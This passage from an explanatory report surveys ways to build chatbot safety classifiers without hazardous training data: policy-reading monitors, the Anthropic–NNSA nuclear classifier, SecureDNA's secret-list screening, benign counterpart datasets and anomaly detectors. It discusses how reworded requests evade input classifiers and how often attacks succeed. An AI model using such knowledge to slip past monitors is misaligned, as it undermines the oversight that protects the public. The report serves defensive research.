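OpenAI limits the cost by running its policy reader, Safety Reasoner, only on relevant texts. For biology, a small, fast classifier first decides whether a text is about the subject. If it is, Safety Reasoner checks it against a detailed written taxonomy, which sorts the chatbot's answers by how the system should respond to them. OpenAI has used this arrangement for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer.

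If 2% of a chatbot's traffic were about biology, the slow model would have to process only that 2%. But the topic classifier has to catch nearly every relevant text, because any text it misses never reaches the second stage. If it passes on 98% of harmful texts and Safety Reasoner flags 90% of those, together they catch about 88% (all these percentages are invented).

The topic classifier can raise many false alarms without bothering anyone, because each one only sends a harmless text to a second check. That check gets its rules from the taxonomy, so experts can add to what it looks for without anyone writing a harmful answer.

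That makes the design promising for a builder who wants to avoid hazardous examples, but OpenAI hasn't shown that its own monitor, Safety Reasoner, was built without them. Its statement about adding no biological data covers only gpt-oss-safeguard, while Safety Reasoner learned from experts' labels, which may have included some on biological content. Safety Reasoner also did better than gpt-oss-safeguard on the test with several policies, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

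The second stage still takes a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning, often because it began with strict policies and relaxed them as it learned more about the risks. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs alongside the chatbot so that the user doesn't have to wait. It can still intervene later, but the user might already have read part of a harmful answer.

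### The nuclear classifier

A company that writes its own policy needs to know what to look for, and for nuclear weapons, much of that knowledge is secret. In August 2025 Anthropic described how it had built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't share everything it knew, and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of its users' conversations.

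NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment to find out what nuclear help it would give. They drew on this work to list warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

A warning sign can point to a forbidden activity without explaining how to do it. For example, a chocolatier asked how to spot someone tempering chocolate might list an interest in why bars turn out streaky, a need for a thermometer accurate to half a degree, and questions about rewarming chocolate that has just cooled. Each sign is innocent alone, but together they suggest tempering, even if the person never uses the word. The list includes none of the temperatures needed to do it.

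To test the classifier, Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts, some concerning and some benign, using examples the NNSA had supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300 and cites privacy as the reason for not using real conversations. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

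The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Together these figures show what the test contained. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so if h is the harmful share of the test,

0.052 · h = 0.038

and h is about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would be harmful, of which the classifier missed 11 or so. Only about 81 would be harmless, too few to establish that false alarms are rare.

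So Anthropic did generate hazardous text for this classifier, but it was probably mild and mostly requests rather than answers. The NNSA's examples presumably contained nothing the agency considered too sensitive to share. Anthropic mostly writes about "prompts" but uses the word "exchanges" once or twice, so the test may have included some answers.

It is less clear whether Anthropic used generated text for training. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that synthetic prompts were used for both training and testing. Anthropic mentions them only for testing and doesn't explain how its staff turned the indicators into a classifier. If they just put the list in a language model's prompt, the classifier needed no harmful training examples. If they had a model write examples for each indicator, their method was closer to Sharma and colleagues'.

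Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, where it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing them. A second step, in which a model summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers. This was a small but useful check, because the testers didn't know the classifier was running and so hadn't written their prompts with it in mind.

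The list of indicators could have gaps that none of these tests would detect. It grew out of a year of questioning Claude, and if Claude had learned little sensitive nuclear material, its answers would have shown little about what a better-informed model could reveal. The NNSA's staff have their own knowledge of the subject, which should make the list less dependent on Claude's. But the test prompts came from the same agency's examples, so a danger missing from the list was probably missing from the test too. Outside researchers can't easily check for gaps because Anthropic hasn't published the indicators.

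### How much a rule can give away

The NNSA had to decide how much detail to put in its list, and anyone who writes a policy on a dangerous subject has the same decision to make. The chocolate rule shows what is at stake. A vague version might read:

> Flag any text that asks for or gives help with tempering chocolate.

A precise version might read:

> Flag any text with instructions to heat a substance to about 50 °C, cool it to about 28 °C and warm it to about 31 °C, because these steps temper dark chocolate.

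The second rule is a recipe, because anyone who reads it learns the three temperatures. Readers also know the temperatures are right, since an expert wrote them down for a classifier to use. In Bostrom's terms, the precise rule is a data hazard, while the vague one is at most an attention hazard.

| Text to check | Vague rule | Precise rule |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I temper dark chocolate?" | Catches it | Misses it, because it contains no temperatures |
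| A recipe for "the brown paste" with all three temperatures | Catches it only if the model recognises tempering | Catches it |
| A chocolate recipe that tells the reader to judge by feel | Probably catches it | Misses it |

The vague rule works for most texts, but the model needs its own knowledge to recognise disguised ones. A model trained on filtered data may lack that knowledge, and would then need the precise rule or labelled examples. Filtering the training data and keeping hazardous detail out of the policy are both sensible precautions, but combining them makes the classifier worse at recognising disguised texts.

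A compromise is to describe the type of detail without giving it:

> Flag any text that gives target temperatures for cooling and rewarming a cocoa product or something that behaves like one.

This would catch many disguised recipes. It reveals that the method involves cooling and rewarming, which is some help to a beginner, but it leaves out the temperatures. OpenAI takes a similar approach in its published policies for teenagers' safety. Its policy on dangerous stunts allows discussion and news reports as long as they don't give enough detail to copy the stunt.

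Policy writers can also make a rule precise by citing a public list. The chemical-weapons policy that Sharma and colleagues published refers to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It names broad stages of work, such as production, without describing them, so readers learn little that the treaty doesn't already make public.

This works only for hazards on the public list. If scientists discovered a new hazard and kept it quiet, a company couldn't name it in a policy without telling everyone who handles the policy. A policy reader also receives the whole policy every time it checks a text. When OpenAI tested whether users could get the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model to reveal its operator's instructions, the model did not reveal them in about 87% of cases. Chatbot users normally don't see the classifier's output, which makes such a leak much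 less likely, but the company's staff and contractors may see both the output and the policy.

### Matching against a list that nobody can read

Companies that make DNA to order have the same problem with secret lists. They compare each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms to avoid supplying parts of a pathogen. SecureDNA, a project that offers free screening, says these databases have to be public, so adding a new threat gives potential attackers a blueprint. The comparison also flags many harmless orders that resemble a hazard, and experts have to examine each one.

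SecureDNA instead looks for exact matches to short DNA fragments. Its builders choose a few fragments that each hazard needs to function, and add variants that they predict would work equally well. A fragment of 30 DNA letters has 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, possible forms. Even with a hypothetical list of a billion fragments, a random fragment would match one on the list only about once in a billion tries. Real DNA isn't random, so the builders also have to leave out fragments that are found in harmless organisms.

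To keep the list secret, SecureDNA stores each fragment in scrambled form, much as a website stores passwords. Ordinary scrambling would not be enough. The genomes of known pathogens are public, so an attacker could scramble every fragment of them and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key, and no one can scramble a fragment without help from the servers that hold it. In simplified form, the scrambled version of a fragment x is

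F(x) = H(x)ᵏ

Here H turns the fragment into a number, k is the secret key, and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number. The difficulty is computing F(x) for a customer's order without showing the order to the servers or the key to the customer.

As an example with small numbers, suppose the fixed number is 23, H turns a fragment into 4, and the secret key is 5.

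1. The DNA company picks a random number, 3, and computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. It sends only the 18.
2. The key servers raise 18 to the power of 5, which leaves 3, and send that back. They can't tell that the original number was 4.
3. The DNA company raises 3 to the power of 4, which undoes its own random step. The result is 81, which leaves 12.

Scrambling the fragment directly gives the same answer, since 4⁵ = 1,024 also leaves a remainder of 12. The company then checks whether 12 is on the database's list. It learns whether the order contains a match but can't read the list, and the servers never see the order. In the real system, the numbers are too large for anyone to work backwards by trying them all, and the key is split among several servers so that no single server has the whole key.

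An attacker could still submit fragments one at a time and note which ones the system flags, so SecureDNA limits the number of queries. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* identifies a weakness in how the system's parts verify one another, which could let an attacker bypass those limits in some circumstances.

A similar system for chatbots would be attractive because government experts could contribute warning signs that no AI company could read. But the method depends on exact matches, which suit DNA better than text. A DNA sequence needs certain letters in a certain order to function, and experts can predict many of the changes that would leave it working. Nobody could list in advance every way to word an instruction. For example, "Cool it to 28 degrees", "let it drop to twenty-eight" and "stop when it feels slightly cool on your lip"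 give a cook much the same instruction in completely different words.

Scrambling also hides how similar two texts are. Changing a single letter makes the scrambled version look unrelated to the previous one, so the system can't recognise a near match. A system that reported similarity would reveal the secret texts, because an attacker could change a text little by little and use the score to get closer to them.

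Even an exact match would often mislead in ordinary language, since the same sentence about cooling chocolate might appear in a recipe or in a complaint about one. The method could work for a list of rare names, like the one Chen, Tucker and colleagues used to filter documents. Experts could add a sensitive name without revealing it to the company, though the company would learn it as soon as a user typed it and triggered a match.

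## Pairing harmful requests with benign counterparts

A classifier trained on labelled examples needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones, and the harmless ones are safe to write, share and inspect. The most useful may be benign counterparts, which share a harmful text's topic and vocabulary but differ in what they ask for or why.

### Why a near miss teaches more than random text

Suppose again that the policy forbids help with tempering chocolate. A pair might look like this:

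- Harmful: "What temperatures do I need to temper dark chocolate for glossy bars?"
- Benign: "At what temperature does tempered dark chocolate lose its gloss in a shop window?"

A classifier that relies on the word "temper" would block both requests, although the second comes from a shopkeeper arranging a display. It would also miss a request about "the brown paste". If all its harmless training examples were random requests, such as emails to landlords, training would not correct these errors, because the keyword alone would perfectly separate those examples from the harmful ones.

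In a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, a training example changes the weight of word i by

Δwᵢ = η · (y − p) · xᵢ

Here p is the classifier's score for the example, y is 1 if the example is harmful and 0 if it isn't, xᵢ is the number of times the word appears in the example, and η is a small constant that sets the size of each correction. An email to a landlord doesn't contain "temper", so xᵢ is 0 and training on any number of such emails leaves the word's weight unchanged.

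The shopkeeper's question does contain "temper" if the classifier treats "tempered" as a form of it. If the classifier scores that question at 0.9, the correction lowers the word's weight by 0.9η. The harmful request, also scored at 0.9, raises it by only 0.1η. The weight falls until the two corrections cancel out, and the classifier has to rely on other differences between the sentences.

Paired requests can differ in incidental wording, such as the phrase "shop window", which is a poor guide to what someone wants. A classifier trained on only one pair could still rely on that phrase. Training on a thousand pairs with different harmless settings would leave few shortcuts that work for all of them.

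### Evidence from film reviews and sentence pairs

Researchers first studied this method on harmless subjects. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the verdicts of about 2,400 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews learned to use irrelevant clues, such as the film's genre. The table shows how often a small neural network judged reviews correctly.

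| Trained on | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on both sets had twice as much data, which may explain part of its lead. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Students are inside a lecture hall" implies "Students are indoors" and contradicts "Students are on the soccer field".

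A language model trained on 8,300 examples, most of them edited versions of others, got 67.1% of the edited test items right. Training on 8,300 ordinary examples gave 55.4%, and training on 500,000 gave only 64.3%. On the ordinary test, however, the model trained on edited examples scored 73.5%, while the one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples scored 77.8%. Edited examples therefore can't replace ordinary text in a safety classifier's training data, since most of the text it classifies will be ordinary.

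For the film reviews, the workers started from existing reviews and wrote only the counterparts, which took about five minutes each. A safety team could likewise take harmful requests from existing collections and write only the benign counterparts. This would satisfy the second reading of "without generating hazardous examples".

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used near misses for testing. A contrast set is a group of slight variations on one test item, usually with a different correct answer. If the original caption correctly describes two dogs in a photograph, the variations might mention two cats or three dogs. A model passes only if it judges every item correctly. Across ten datasets, leading models scored up to 25% lower on these variations than on the original tests. About a week of one person's work produced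 1,000 items. A failure proves that the model's boundary is in the wrong place, but a pass doesn't prove that it is in the right place, because nobody can write every variation.

Gardner and colleagues contrast these sets with adversarial examples, which change the wording so that the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. A disguised harmful request is an adversarial example. A builder needs disguised requests to train a classifier to flag harmful text that looks harmless, and also needs benign counterparts so that the classifier learns to allow text that only looks harmful.

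Very small edits can also mislead a classifier. Harmful and harmless texts usually differ in several ways, but edits that follow a simple pattern change only one or two of them. According to *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), training on such edits can lead a model to neglect the other differences. If every benign chocolate request only replaced "temper" with "store", the classifier might never learn that a request for exact temperatures is a warning sign. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues used a language model to make larger, more natural changes to film reviews. In some settings, training on the results worked better than training on manual edits.

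### HaloGuard's benign mirrors

Astroware AI, an American company, applied the method to safety classifiers on a large scale. Its July 2026 technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0*, describes two open-weight classifiers, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Both read only the user's request.

Astroware wrote 46 policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a list of words it shares with legitimate activities and a list of the activities most easily confused with it. For arson, one such activity is analyzing fire-investigation reports.

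A language model then writes a harmful request and a benign "mirror" together, with the same tone and much of the same vocabulary. The mirror covers the topic from one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or detection. To keep the mirrors realistic, Astroware based them on real statutes, court cases and agencies. It checked these references and corrected the roughly 3% it found to be wrong.

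The finished dataset has about 1.26 million records, of which 35% are harmful requests, 48% are harmless requests close to a harmful policy, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. Astroware adds the same disguises, such as role-play or a claim of authority, to both harmful and harmless requests so that the classifier can't infer the label from the disguise. It also keeps both halves of a pair together when dividing the data for training and testing. Otherwise, the classifier could do well on a test item because it had trained on the other half of the pair.

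The clearest evidence for balancing harmful and harmless requests comes from an early mistake by Astroware, which translated only the harmful ones into other languages. The classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Translating the harmless requests too helped, but the smaller released model still flags 68.5% of harmless requests in the Indian and Nepali languages tested and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian ones.

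HaloGuard's training data contains hundreds of thousands of harmful requests, but Astroware didn't need harmful answers because it trained no classifier for answers. The training therefore fits the first and loosest reading of "without generating hazardous examples". The testing doesn't quite fit, because Astroware runs an ongoing contest in which people attack a chatbot guarded by HaloGuard and a language model scores the chatbot's answers, some of which may be harmful.

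Ordinary models, including gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4.20, translated most of the harmful requests, typically refusing 5% to 20% in each language. A builder who needs only requests may therefore manage without a helpful-only model. However, the refusals might be concentrated in the subjects that matter here, such as biological weapons.

On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9%, a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. The best of the other open classifiers, with 7 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 87.0%. There are several reasons for caution about these figures:

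- Astroware drew on the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks. It kept the test portions out, but the classifier still had a chance to learn those benchmarks' style and labelling habits.
- In its results by language, the technical report gives a false-positive rate of 22.1% for English, far above the 4.3% it gives elsewhere. It also gives two different rates for the larger model, 4.7% and 3.5%.
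- Astroware reviewed 1,420 mistakes and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were errors in the benchmarks, which lowered the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. Some of its examples are convincing, such as a request for a joke about men that a benchmark had labelled harmful. But the company was marking its own work against its own policy.

Astroware also didn't train a version without the mirrors, so nobody can tell how much they contributed. The improvement could have come from the detailed policies, the disguises or the amount of data.

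The benchmarks cover toxic conversation and general harmful requests, but none tests expert biology. Astroware also allows less around weapons of mass destruction than around most other subjects. Near its chemical-weapons policy, it permits requests about treaties, laboratory safety, decontamination, history and basic chemistry. A virologist's question about a routine experiment may not fit any comparable category for biology. Because the benign counterparts deliberately leave out practical detail, the classifier could learn that any practical question about a pathogen is harmful.

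### The harmless half of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic ran the kind of test that HaloGuard lacks, but removed a broader set of examples. Sharma and colleagues left out the examples written from the harmless half of the policy and kept a pool of general harmless text in the training data. Robustness was over 40% better with the policy-based examples than without them, so the general text was not an adequate substitute.

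Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because they let the builder lower the threshold for blocking. Suppose harmful texts score between 0.6 and 0.9, and many harmless chemistry questions score up to 0.8. To avoid blocking those questions, the builder has to set the threshold at 0.8 and miss every harmful text below it. If training on better harmless examples brings the chemistry questions down to 0.5, the builder can lower the threshold to 0.6 and catch nearly all the harmful texts.

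Sharma and colleagues then removed three parts of the harmless half, one at a time: harmless chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry, and everyday subjects such as gardening and essay writing. Removing any of them made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, but no single part mattered most for both classifiers. The experiment therefore supports choosing harmless examples deliberately, but it does not show that those closest to the forbidden subject are the best.

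The everyday part also contains near misses in wording. "Purification of natural gas" and "Developing release systems for a computer program" repeat phrases from the harmful half of the policy in innocent settings. A keyword classifier could wrongly flag them, even though their subjects have little to do with chemical weapons.

Other near misses seemed to hurt training. To balance the machine-written attacks in their training data, Sharma and colleagues generated harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons and how civilians can protect themselves. They later dropped these questions for being close enough to the forbidden topics to add noise. Yet questions about law and history are typical of HaloGuard's mirrors. Neither company has published measurements that would settle the disagreement.

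Wrong labels may explain it better than closeness does. A language model wrote Anthropic's harmless conversations from lists that included harmful topics, and a conversation that begins with a treaty could move on to production. If the classifier correctly gives such a conversation a score of 0.95 but it is labelled "harmless", the training penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A correctly labelled harmful text with the same score has a penalty of only about 0.05. If just 2% of such texts are labelled wrongly, they contribute more to the total penalty than all the correctly labelled ones.

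Random harmless text carries almost no risk of mislabelling, since nobody would confuse an email to a landlord with a weapons protocol. The most informative examples also do the most damage when mislabelled, so a builder should use experts' time to check them. Astroware has a language model compare each record with the policy and rewrite it if it no longer matches. A human expert could do the same for requests without reading any harmful answers.

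### How far requests alone can go

Better pairs could improve an input classifier, but it would still check only what the user writes. Anthropic's input classifier alone cut the success rate of attacks from about 14% to 2%, while both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. This difference matters more because attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once at a rate of 2%, and a 22% chance at 0.5%.

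These rates also come from the prototype that blocked too much ordinary traffic to be sold. An input classifier with a tolerable false-positive rate would probably stop fewer attacks.

The answer can contain things that no classifier could detect from the request. "How does tempering work?" might get a sentence about cocoa-butter crystals or a complete recipe, and a policy could reasonably allow only the first. A question about "a shiny brown coating", like the harmless-sounding rewordings in Anthropic's contest, omits the forbidden part, which the chatbot then supplies in its answer. The chatbot may also include more than the user asked for, or combine a harmless request with a document that the input classifier did not check.

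Benign counterparts teach a classifier that forbidden vocabulary doesn't always mean a forbidden request, but they don't solve the problem of reworded requests, which may contain none of that vocabulary. If an attacker and a pastry student both ask about the shiny coating in the same words, an input classifier has to block both or neither.

Astroware trained HaloGuard on requests of up to 1,200 tokens. HaloGuard divides longer requests into overlapping sections and flags the whole request if any section looks harmful. Each section therefore adds another chance of a false alarm. If each had a 4.3% false-positive rate and errors were independent, a benign request with four sections would have a 16% chance of being flagged. The method can also miss a harmful request whose parts are scattered across sections.

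A builder who refuses to generate harmful answers could train an input classifier on pairs of harmful and benign requests, and check the answers with a slower classifier that applies a written policy.

### Harmless stand-ins and mild examples

A builder might also train an answer classifier on less dangerous text and hope that it recognises hazardous answers. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Astroware tested the two ways of doing this, so the reasoning below is untested.

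The first uses harmless stand-ins, which are detailed instructions for a harmless procedure that resembles a hazardous one in structure. A tempering recipe and a history of chocolate share a subject, but only the recipe tells the reader what to do. After training on many such pairs about bread, beer and pottery glazes, a classifier might recognise detailed instructions on any subject. A separate topic classifier, trained on textbooks and news reports, would recognise dangerous subjects. The system would combine their scores:

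block if s_topic > τ₁ and s_detail > τ₂

Here s_topic and s_detail are the two scores, and τ₁ and τ₂ are their thresholds. Neither classifier needs a harmful answer in its training data. But the rule would also block a vaccine maker's protocol, which is detailed and about a dangerous subject. The rule would work better as a first stage that sends such texts to a policy-reading classifier.

The approach also assumes that instructions look similar enough across subjects, and the most closely related evidence is discouraging. Astroware found that an early classifier missed far more harmful requests in translation than in English. Sharma and colleagues report that when they trained a chatbot to resist previously successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code. Generalizing from chocolate to virology could be harder than generalizing across languages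 or from text to code.

The second way is to train on mildly harmful answers and rely on the classifier to flag severe ones. This should work if severe answers contain more of the same features. If a classifier scores a recipe with one correct temperature at 0.7, it would presumably score a recipe with all three correct higher. The method could fail if severe answers look different in kind. Expert instructions may be terse and technical, much like ordinary research, and Anthropic's classifiers already had trouble recognising graduate-level chemistry questions as harmless.

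The policy also limits which mild examples a builder can label as harmful. Anthropic's policy allows very basic or vague information about chemical weapons, so labelling such text as harmful would teach the classifier to block permitted content. The harmful examples would have to be clearly forbidden but reveal little, which leaves a narrow range.

Researchers could test both ideas without hazardous text by using chocolate making in place of the hazardous topic. To test stand-ins, they could train a classifier on instructions for bread and beer and test it on instructions for chocolate. To test mild examples, they could train one on vague recipes for tempering chocolate and test it on complete ones. They would compare each classifier's detection rate with that of a classifier trained on complete tempering recipes, at the same false-positive rate. If the stand-ins or mild examples did much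 worse even on chocolate, there would be little reason to try them on weapons.

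## Detectors trained on benign text only

An anomaly detector learns from benign text alone, so its training meets the strictest reading of "without generating hazardous examples". Its builder doesn't have to decide what harmful text looks like, as they would when using mild examples or harmless stand-ins.

According to *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021), such a detector needs up to three parts: a model of normal data, a measure of how well a new item fits it, and a threshold. A bank's fraud detector might learn a customer's usual purchases, measure how unusual a new one is, and hold the payment if it is too unusual. The method suits fraud detection because honest customers mostly repeat themselves, but it suits chatbots less well because their users often ask unusual, harmless questions.

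### Why rare text isn't always dangerous

An ideal detector would know how likely a text x is among harmful texts, p_h(x), and among benign texts, p_b(x). It would score the text by the likelihood ratio:

λ(x) = p_h(x) / p_b(x)

*Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) explains that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, putting a threshold on this ratio catches at least as much harmful text as any other test with the same false-positive rate.

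An anomaly detector knows only p_b, so it flags texts for which p_b is low. That is the best test only if p_h is the same for every text, which would mean that harmful texts are spread evenly over everything a person could write. Three questions with invented probabilities show what goes wrong when they aren't, if the policy again forbids help with tempering chocolate:

| Question | Among benign texts | Among harmful texts | λ |
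|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I melt chocolate for brownies?" | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |
| "Why does my cocoa butter show two melting peaks?" | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion | 0.1 |
| "What temperatures make dark chocolate set glossy?" | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |

The likelihood ratio clearly separates the third question from the others. But the second question, from a food scientist, is ten times rarer among benign texts, so an anomaly detector scores it as more suspicious than the harmful one. Any threshold that catches the tempering question also blocks the scientist's. Collecting more benign text of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that the scientist's question is rare.

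Because the true probability of a sentence is unknown in practice, a detector turns each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and measures the distances between them. The scientist's question might then be close to other questions about food, and the harmful one far from anything benign. Whether the method works depends on how often this happens.

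### Trust The Typical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called T3, whose name refers to the idea of typicality in information theory. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But typical sequences have about 600 heads, so anyone who saw 1,000 would suspect a different coin. Ganguly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how far 10,000 safe texts were from their average. Most were in a thin shell around the average, and hardly any were near it. T3 therefore compares a text with its neighbours instead of measuring its distance from the average.

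The builder starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections. Three text encoders, which are small language models, each turn every prompt into a list of numbers that marks a position in space. For each encoder, T3 then computes four measures for a new text:

- Precision and density use a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach its nearest few safe neighbours. Precision records whether the new text falls inside any of these balls, and density how many it falls inside.
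- Coverage and recall use a ball around the new text, just large enough to reach its nearest few neighbours among the other texts under test. Coverage records whether the ball contains any safe prompt, and recall what share of the safe prompts it contains.

Finally, a one-class model learns which combinations of these 12 numbers are normal for safe text. One version fits a set of overlapping bell curves to the safe examples, and another draws a boundary around them. About 1,000 safe prompts were enough to get close to full performance on most tests. T3 slowed a chatbot's writing by only 1.5% to 6% when it checked the answers every 20 tokens.

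### What T3's results measure

Ganguly and colleagues mainly report a false-positive rate, which they define as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. The published figures don't fit that definition. In the over-refusal test, the rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but doesn't match any whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the rate is 4.35%, or 2 of the 46. The figures seem to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it lets 95% of safe prompts through.

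All the figures in the table are read that way, and those for T3 come from its bell-curve version. The last column gives the best result in each test from the other detectors, most of which are older anomaly detectors or classifiers trained on harmful examples.

| Test | Missed by T3 | Missed by the best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social-media posts) | 2.5% | 51.7% |
| PolyGuard (cybersecurity) | 2.7% | 75.5% |
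| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| OR-Bench (over-refusal) | 22.2% | 14.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| XSTest (harmful prompts worded like harmless ones) | 81.4% | 73.8% |

If this reading is right, the claimed reduction in false positives of up to 40 times is a reduction in missed attacks. The false-positive rate would be 5% throughout, which is far too high for a classifier that blocks requests on its own.

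### Telling datasets apart

T3 saw no harmful examples in training, and its excellent cybersecurity result may reflect the topic of the prompts rather than their harmfulness. The harmful prompts came from a collection of cybersecurity violations and the safe ones from general collections of instructions to chatbots, so T3 could do well by separating prompts about computer security from the rest. It might score a harmless question about securing a server as equally unfamiliar.

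Most of the other tests have the same flaw. An offensive social-media post differs from an instruction such as "Summarise this article" in length, spelling and purpose, and a polite post would differ in the same ways. T3 does best where the harmful items look least like chatbot instructions, and worst on XSTest, where they look like ordinary questions. One could check for this flaw simply by running the harmless posts from the same social-media collections through T3 and counting how many it flags.

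In one experiment, the safe and harmful texts did come from one source, a set of conversations published by Anthropic called hh-rlhf. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on the answers that people had preferred and tested it on the ones they had rejected. T3 and every other method did about as well as guessing. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the preferred answers, which contain plenty of toxic language and often differ from the rejected ones by only a few words. According to an appendix, hh-rlhf also supplied a quarter of T3's usual safe training prompts, so T3's usual training text wasn't entirely benign either.

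The over-refusal test is fairer because OR-Bench contains safe prompts that sound toxic as well as truly toxic ones. Ganguly and colleagues trained a separate detector on 3,500 of the safe prompts. One version reached an AUROC of 0.93, which means it had a 93% chance of ranking a random toxic prompt above a random safe one (guessing would give 50%). An anomaly detector can apparently distinguish some safe prompts that sound toxic from truly toxic ones if its training text includes similar safe prompts. But LlamaGuard 3, a general safety classifier without that training, missed fewer of the toxic prompts.

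The other texts in the test also help T3 somewhat. Suppose a hateful post is 0.3 away from the nearest safe prompt (all these distances are invented). If the test contains thousands of hateful posts, the post's nearest neighbours may be only 0.1 away. A ball around the post that reaches only that far contains no safe prompts, which marks the post as unusual. In real traffic, where such posts are rare, its nearest neighbours might be 0.5 away, and the larger ball would probably include some safe prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues left out the two measures that use this ball, the share missed rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. They report how fast T3 runs inside a working chatbot, but not how much it catches there.

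In a smaller study with similar results, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) built a detector from 200 safe prompts. The detector measures the angle between a small language model's activations and the main direction along which safe prompts vary. In one model family, safe prompts had an average angle of about 1.17 radians with a standard deviation of 0.27, and harmful prompts averaged 1.80, more than two standard deviations away. Across six models, the AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.964.

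The harmful prompts all came from AdvBench, and their angles varied about a tenth as much as those of the safe prompts. The detector separated them perfectly from XSTest's harmless but aggressive-sounding prompts on all six models, but less well from ordinary safe prompts. The perfect scores on what seems the harder task suggest that AdvBench's prompts are very alike.

Another of Llorente-Saguer's results depends less on the choice of datasets. Two of the six models could no longer refuse requests, and the detector worked almost as well on them as on the versions that still could. A model's activations evidently contain information about a request whether or not the model refuses it.

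### The local-sparsity study

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested anomaly detectors on six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. Their benign data includes mathematics, code, general questions and the harmless parts of the harmful benchmarks. This mix reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the detector may be telling datasets apart instead of detecting harm. The detector uses the activations at the last token of the model's own answer, so it can act only after the answer is complete.

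A language model's activations mix many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. In some of these models, it turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 numbers called features, of which only about 100 are active for any one text. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as "recipe" or "temperature". Training minimises

loss = ‖a − D(E(a))‖² + λ₁ · Σ|E(a)|

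Here a is the list of activations, E turns it into features, and D turns the features back into activations. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises active features, so most features stay at zero, and λ₁ sets the balance between the two terms. "Local sparsity" in the title means that similar texts tend to share the same few active features, so a detector can ignore nearly all the others.

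The study's simpler method, FreqMask-KM, sorts the benign texts into 50 to 200 clusters of similar texts and keeps the 25 to 400 features that are active most often. It assigns a new text to the nearest cluster and adds up the differences from that cluster's average:

s(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, over the kept features j

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the new text, and μⱼ is its average in the cluster. If a cluster of recipes averages 2, 1 and 0 on three features and a new text has 2, 0 and 3, the score is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

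The method keeps only features that are common in benign text, so it would probably discard one that is active only for tempering instructions. It has to detect ordinary features at unusual strengths instead. Some of the study's other experiments suggest that attacks differ from benign text mainly in the strength of these ordinary features.

The table compares FreqMask-KM with a linear probe trained on labelled harmful and harmless examples. The last two columns give detection rates at a false-positive rate of 5%.

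| Model | AUROC, FreqMask-KM | AUROC, probe | Detection, FreqMask-KM | Detection, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
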